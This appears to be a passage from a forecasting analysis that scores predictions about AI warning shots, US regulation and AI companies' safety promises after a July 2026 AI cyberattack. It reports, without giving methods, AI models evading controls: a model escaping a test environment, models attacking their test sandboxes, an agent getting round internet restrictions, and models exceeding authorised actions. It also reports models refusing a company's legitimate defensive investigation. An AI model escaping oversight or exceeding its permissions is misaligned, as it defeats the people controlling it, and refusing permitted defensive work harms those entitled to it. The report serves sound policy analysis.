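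In August, Anthropic searched its records and found three similar incidents. On 3 August, the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all data about the attack, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026).

In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that their main motive was the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher. By mid-month, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Axios reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United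 States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". A few days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

In October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". That month, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, declined to rule out a special committee on AI.

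In November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

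In the first week of December, members of Congress introduced two AI bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the strongest so far (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The White House's new force gave AI companies until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

By 4 December, no bill prompted by the attack had become law. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Democrats' majorities will help, but Trump has resisted rules that might hold the industry back and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

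The exit poll is weaker evidence of concern about AI risk than it looks, because it combined AI with data centres. Many people oppose data centres because of electricity bills and water use, and would oppose them even if AI were safe. As late as August, the survey measure that the AI 2027 team used had shown no rise in the share of people who saw AI as an important problem.

### Would the laws have covered the attack?

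One low standard for the adequacy of American laws on advanced AI is whether any of them would have required OpenAI to report the July attack. Choosing a standard after the event is normally suspect, but incident-reporting laws are meant to bring such events to light.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the state laws arguably did not require a report. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Three of them apply only after actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if three conditions hold:

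- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It did so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The July attack may meet the first two conditions, but Arnold and Llerena think the third would be the hardest to meet. Even when a law applies, the company has to report little more than the date and a short summary. Covino and colleagues also think the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds.

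The federal bill that Lieu and Moran introduced after the attack has a similar gap. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents within 15 days, and would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. But it covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July attack began during a test, and one of the models was unreleased. For a company that sells access to a system, the bill also applies only if the system earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would exclude brand-new models.

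Congress could still amend the bill. The three main bills of early December go much further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

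Regulators also need staff who can understand what companies tell them. CNAS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main body for testing advanced AI, gets about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. CNAS and two other think tanks recommend between $59 million and $100 million.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Attention | Laws passed | Laws adequate |
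|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for hope (2013) | Right | Partly right | Not so far |
| Yudkowsky (2017) | Partly wrong | No clear forecast | No clear forecast |
| Hobbhahn (2022) | Wrong about the July attack, right about several earlier incidents | Right so far about Congress, wrong about the EU | Right so far |
| Schubert's reply to Hobbhahn | Right about the July attack | No forecast | No forecast |
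| Barnett (2023) | Right | Partly right | Not so far, but his forecast runs to 2035 |

The optimists' most accurate forecasts were about how much attention AI risk would get. More than four months after the attack, AI safety was a leading subject in Congress. In November a personal scandal involving the head of the chip maker Nvidia took over the headlines, much as Hobbhahn had imagined, but AP reported that it increased the sense of urgency about AI. In July Hobbhahn, who now runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini that the attack "should be a wake-up call", asking for the reaction he had said in his story would not come.

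But *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several incidents from the previous nine months that resembled the July attack and drew little response. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its AI to automate most of a spying campaign. Between December and February someone used AI systems to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had broken out of a test environment, but the details were deep in a 244-page document. In July a security firm described what may be the first fully automated ransomware attacker.

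Whether this record favours Hobbhahn or Schubert depends on which incidents count. Suppose Hobbhahn's view implied a 10% chance that any such incident would have a lasting political effect, and Schubert's implied 50%. The July attack alone would then favour Schubert by 5 to 1. If all four earlier incidents also count, they favour Hobbhahn by (0.9/0.5)⁴, or about 10 to 1, so the full record favours him by about 2 to 1.

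However, Schubert was writing about AI systems that do harm on their own, and in three of the four cases people appear to have set the AI to work. If only the Mythos escape counts, Schubert is ahead by nearly 3 to 1. The list is also a biased sample, because its purpose was to show that people had ignored warnings. A fair test would take every AI incident above some level of harm and check how many were still affecting policy six months later.

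Hobbhahn's view looks better on laws, at least in the United States. Congress has passed nothing in response, and his description of laws that achieve very little is a harsh but not absurd account of the states' reporting rules. He was wrong about Europe if "foundational legislation" includes the AI Act, and it is hard to see what would count if the Act does not. A strong federal law by his 2030 deadline would make him wrong about Congress too.

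The absence of a law also needs to be compared with a baseline. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Congress took 11 months to pass the law that greatly increased funding for American science education. At that speed, a law responding to the July attack would pass in June 2027. Sputnik is the standard example of a country recognizing a threat and acting on it, so a delay of less than five months is little evidence that the United States is failing to do so now.

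Barnett's numerical forecast is also unresolved. If he gave the rules on deception a 75% chance of arriving in the 11 years to the end of 2034, with the same chance each year until they arrived, his forecast implied a 32% chance that they would exist by now. A 20% forecast for the same period implied a 6% chance. The absence of the rules so far favours the 20% forecast by 0.94 to 0.68, or about 1.4 to 1. Barnett's 75% would drop to about 63%, because only eight years are left.

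The state laws don't fulfil his forecast, because they require companies to report some deception they know of but not to test for it. A licensing law like the MONITOR Act might fulfil it if its tests checked for deception.

### How both sides use the same events

Two members of opposing parties introduced a bill within two days of learning the cause of the attack, but the bill is still in committee and might not cover the attack that prompted it. An optimist can point to the reaction and a pessimist to the result, and neither said beforehand which one mattered.

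They can disagree about the September accord in the same way. Six of the most powerful companies in the industry publicly agreed that outsiders should check their work, which would have seemed unlikely when Trump revoked Biden's order. But the companies can ignore the accord without breaking any law, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Both sides will have an early test by January, when it should be clear which companies met the White House deadline for hiring auditors.

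Barnett could also cite the gaps in the bill to support his worry about hasty laws, but one bill is not enough to show that legislators usually make this mistake.

The attack tests Soares's argument, based on the pandemic, that warning shots would not change much. Governments haven't restricted the training of powerful models by law, so he can claim to have been right so far. But he was arguing that governments would not do enough to prevent a catastrophe, and many optimists never expected a single incident with limited damage to make them do enough. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini the day after OpenAI's disclosure that the attack alone might not lead to regulation, but that it followed several other wake-up moments for American regulators. This modest forecast fits the following months better than either extreme.

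A warning shot can also push governments toward responses that nobody worried about AI would choose. Sputnik led the United States to speed up its technology development. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack, leading American models refused to help because its requests looked too much like hacking, so the company had to use a Chinese model. Its head, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance at Oxford, thought governments were more likely to restrict open models. Each of these responses counts as acting on the warning, so a forecast that governments will act needs to specify the action.

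### Did regulation come by default?

Barnett argued that society would regulate AI without much further effort by people worried about extinction, so those people should spend less time arguing for regulation in general and more time making the rules good. One reader replied that people in the AI safety community had worked hard for the policies of 2023, and that the world would look very different without that work. On this view, the events of 2023 show that advocacy works, which is a reason to do more of it.

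Barnett and his critic agreed on what governments had done but disagreed about what governments would have done without the advocates, which nobody observed. Even the clearest result, a law on deception before 2035, would not settle the argument, because Barnett's 60% to 90% is the chance that the United States adopts such rules for any reason, including years of lobbying. If the chance were 40% without advocates and 75% with them, his forecast would be well calibrated, but his claim that the rules come by default would be wrong. If the advocates believed him and stopped, the rules would become less likely.

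Another reader suggested comparing places where the advocates had different amounts of influence. China, where concern about extinction was less influential, passed rules on recommendation algorithms and on faked images and video in 2022, and rules on generative AI in 2023 that require companies to test their models for harmful outputs. European officials drafted the AI Act before that concern was widespread, but key provisions of Biden's order seemed to reflect it. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that governments regulate AI without much prompting from people worried about extinction. Rules aimed at the loss of control over advanced models, including the rules on deception that Barnett forecast, seem to depend more on advocates.

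The response in 2026 has even more possible causes. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July attack got attention partly because the companies themselves stressed its importance, whereas specialist security firms had described the attacks on Mexico. Advocates were also ready. By the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when Kahn and Forlini wrote about the attack, Connor Leahy of the campaign group Control AI was already talking about it to people in Washington, who he said were "freaking out quite a bit". A researcher's resignation and an election in which many voters were angry about data centres may also have contributed, so no one can say how Congress would have reacted to the attack alone.

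## AI companies' safety promises read as forecasts

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response to the July attack, so American AI companies still largely decided for themselves when a model was too dangerous to train or release. Their safety promises were the best-known guide to how they would decide.

A company that promises to pause if a model reaches level X before its safeguards are ready is making a conditional forecast about its own conduct, which nobody can score until that condition is met. The company has far more control over the result than most forecasters do. It decides whether to pause, it usually decides what level X means and whether its model has reached it, and it can withdraw the promise before it has to act on it.

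A withdrawal should therefore count as a result. Suppose ten companies make this promise and all ten approach level X without the safeguards. Four withdraw the promise before it applies, five pause, and one carries on. The companies kept five of the six promises still in force, or 83%, but someone who had relied on all ten got only five pauses.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made the best-known promise of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic said it would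 "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards did not meet the requirements for a model's level.

Anthropic promised to test for the next level each time the effective computing power behind a model quadrupled, and every three months. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, the company would stop training and investigate. It could resume once it had shown that the test was too cautious or put the safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

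Anthropic called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies. A reader who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later defence of the company, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast like Odysseus.

The policy was less binding than that, because the board could amend it after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. In October 2024 Anthropic changed some of the conditions. Under the first version, a model that completed half of a list of tasks about copying itself and gathering resources would have counted as ASL-3. Under the revised version, this ability only prompted further tests and did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. These corrections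 may have been sensible, but a forecasting tournament would not allow anyone to change the resolution criteria partway through.

Anthropic reached the next level, ASL-3, without having to pause. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In 2023 it had guessed that the ASL-3 requirements might start to matter within a year or two, and they did after 20 months. This is the best evidence that the policy worked, since the approaching threshold seems to have led the company to build safeguards it might otherwise have put off.

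### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures the company will take whatever its rivals do from the stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

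This argument may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 and largely rejected it then. The first version allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In explaining how it would measure a model's risk, Anthropic said that dangerous models at other companies would not make dangerous models of its own acceptable, because that reasoning leads to a race to the bottom.

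Anthropic said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others went ahead, so the forecast "if our safeguards fall behind, we will pause" was not tested. But the promise was useful only if it was still in force when the company needed it, and it lasted 29 months. A forecaster who gave it an 80% chance of lasting until March 2026 would receive a Brier penalty of 0.64.

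Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the danger, and it will then match their precautions. Under version 3.0, a model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

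Anthropic may have reached this point, since METR estimated in November that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. But both promises also require good evidence about competitors, who keep much of their work secret. If Anthropic can't tell how close OpenAI is or how careful it has been, neither promise applies. The promises are least likely to apply in a close race between secretive companies, which is when a pause would be hardest to arrange by other means.

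Version 3.0 also contains a promise that outsiders could check more easily. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge the danger, Anthropic must show the full report to an independent expert and ask for public comments within 30 days. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has a section on external review. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic keeps this promise if the company accepts that its models have crossed the threshold and publishes a heavily redacted report.

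### OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, allowed the company to continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or below, and to release it only if that risk was "medium" or below. The level above "high" was "critical".

The document included an imaginary case in which OpenAI's staff forecast that a model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model until safeguards are ready, and an outside auditor confirms that they work before the model reaches that level.

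In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these rules with a revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is now Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The first test had previously required such exploits "across all software projects", so the revision made the Critical level easier to reach and the rule stricter. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

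OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. It kept the right to lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous system with weaker ones. Before doing this, it had to announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

A critic pointed out at the time, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. Some readers assumed a firmer rule than either document contained. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, for example, interprets Critical as "do not train further", and suggests returning to an earlier version of the model or even deleting it.

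### What OpenAI did when Astra became Critical

The test came sixteen months later, with the model that OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra.

- On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
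- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.
- On 28 August it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

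AFP reported that the release to selected customers began on 3 September. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when Astra counted as Critical. On a strict reading, the company should have halted all development of Astra on 7 August, because it already suspected that the model was Critical and had not finished its standard for safeguards. It instead continued some training and testing under the new controls. On a lenient reading, Astra became Critical only when OpenAI formally said so. The company had described its new requirements by then, so the promise did not require a halt.

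The lenient reading fits the wording, but it would make the promise nearly worthless. A company that decides both when a model is Critical and when the safeguards are sufficient can announce both judgments on the same day, as OpenAI did, and never have to halt.

The company's forecast about its own framework seems to have been wrong. On 18 August, eleven days after it first suspected that Astra was Critical, it was still planning to revise the framework. It also had far less notice than in its hypothetical case of 2023, with a few days of test results on an existing model rather than a forecast six months ahead.

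OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards were sufficient came mostly from its own tests. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12 of the cyberattack requests, leaving OpenAI's other filters to catch those.

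The table sets out the main promises and what became of them.

| Promise | Condition | Was it met? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training or delay release | Safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | No, by Anthropic's account | Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2025: halt development | A model is Critical and OpenAI has not specified safeguards to match | Disputed | Partial pauses, then release |
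| OpenAI, 2025: expects to update its framework first | A model is about to become Critical | Yes, in August 2026 | The update was still only planned on 18 August |
| Anthropic, 2026: delay development if it leads | It has a highly capable model and no rival is close | First half perhaps, second half doubtful | Nothing to score yet |
| Anthropic, 2026: independent review | A heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model | Not clear | Nothing to score yet |

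### The pauses of 2026

An optimist can point out that both companies slowed down to their own disadvantage. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said that under the stricter rules staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

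OpenAI paused again in September, announcing that it would stop other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Then, on 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

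OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is the strongest evidence for the optimists' view, because the company had planned to sell the model within weeks. The decision also fits the framework's general rule against releasing a dangerous model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

The pauses fit the promises less well, and someone relying on the policies alone would have predicted only some of them. The Critical threshold did lead OpenAI to pause the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, and the company cited Astra's possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face incident as its two reasons for slowing down in August. But Anthropic paused six months after dropping its commitment to do so.

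Hardly anybody seems to have forecast these pauses with a probability and a date. After companies pledged in Seoul in May 2024 to adopt policies like Anthropic's, a critic in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* wrote that they did not expect Anthropic to pause and wait for sufficient safeguards. It is debatable whether several weeks without some kinds of training refutes that.

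Whether the pauses favour optimists or pessimists depends on what each would have predicted. Suppose an optimist in 2023 had given a 60% chance that a leading company would pause at least some training for safety reasons by the end of 2026, including a 30% chance of a complete halt. Suppose a pessimist had given 20% and 5%. The optimist then gave a 30% chance to a partial pause, which is what happened, and the pessimist gave it 15%, so the outcome favours the optimist by 2 to 1. If they had bet only on a complete halt, the pessimist would have won.

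Outsiders also cannot easily verify a pause. They can see that a company has not released a product, and users can notice some safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), for example, reported OpenAI's warning that Astra might stop legitimate work by mistake. But outsiders cannot see which training runs are idle, so a company might describe a delay as a safety measure when the real cause was a chip shortage or a disappointing model. Press reports also gave different reasons for OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

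METR's investigation inside Anthropic in November shows that a company can give outsiders enough access to check such claims. A similar check on a pause would need records of computing use from before, during and after it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The thresholds in the companies' policies concern rare events, so they have produced only a handful of results. A larger set of promises is easier to score. In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies to make voluntary commitments on AI safety, and others joined later. These included commitments to have outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect the models from theft and to help people recognise AI-generated content.

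*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave each company points for publicly verifiable actions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most advanced AI, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%.

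Someone who took the promises at face value and gave every point on the rubric a 100% chance would have a Brier score of nearly 0.5, almost twice the score for answering 50% to everything.

The scores are probably too harsh on the companies, because the rubric measures what they disclosed as well as what they did. A company that protects its models well but publishes nothing about it gets no points. The commitments are also vague, so Wang and colleagues often had to decide what would count as keeping one. In another respect the scores may be too generous, since they don't show what the companies would have done without making promises, and OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models for dangerous abilities anyway.

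Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of the uncertainty. The companies made their promises to the White House, but nobody set up a way to monitor compliance or report progress to the public. Later promises have been a little better in this respect. The 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse adopted some of Wang and colleagues' recommendations, and the accord of September 2026 relies on auditors.

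### What defenders and critics expected

In October 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended policies like Anthropic's as a compromise between people who wanted to pause AI immediately and people who saw no danger yet. He expected conditional promises to be a step towards regulation. He had a personal interest in Anthropic because he is married to its president, and he later joined the company. Critics expected competition to weaken the promises once they became hard to keep.

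The defenders correctly predicted that the idea would spread. The same critic who did not expect Anthropic to pause thought its policy had probably been a substantial catalyst for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, the Seoul pledges and a Californian bill that would have required safety plans. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, but the following year he signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of step, although a company can still rewrite its framework. How much the voluntary policies contributed is less clear, since legislators might have asked for safety plans anyway.

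The critics were right about the most prominent promise, and the reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing it was almost exactly the one they had predicted. If a defender had given the promise a 70% chance of surviving until March 2026 and a critic had given it 40%, its withdrawal would favour the critic by 2 to 1, because the critic's estimate implied a 60% chance of withdrawal and the defender's implied 30%. The evidence would be stronger if several companies had made equally firm promises and then dropped them.

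Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the withdrawal led many outsiders to expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans". This forecast is hard to score for Anthropic, because only the company knows how much its pauses hurt its business. Applied to AI companies in general, it did badly within seven months, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1.

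Defenders can reply that voluntary promises were only supposed to last until governments took over, and Anthropic cited the lack of regulation when it gave up its own. This fairly describes what Karnofsky wanted, but it changes the forecast from "these promises will lead to regulation" to "these promises will hold if regulation comes soon enough". The first forecast has partly come true, but the second can't be scored, because in February 2026 the United States had no federal law that would have made Anthropic's competitors pause too.
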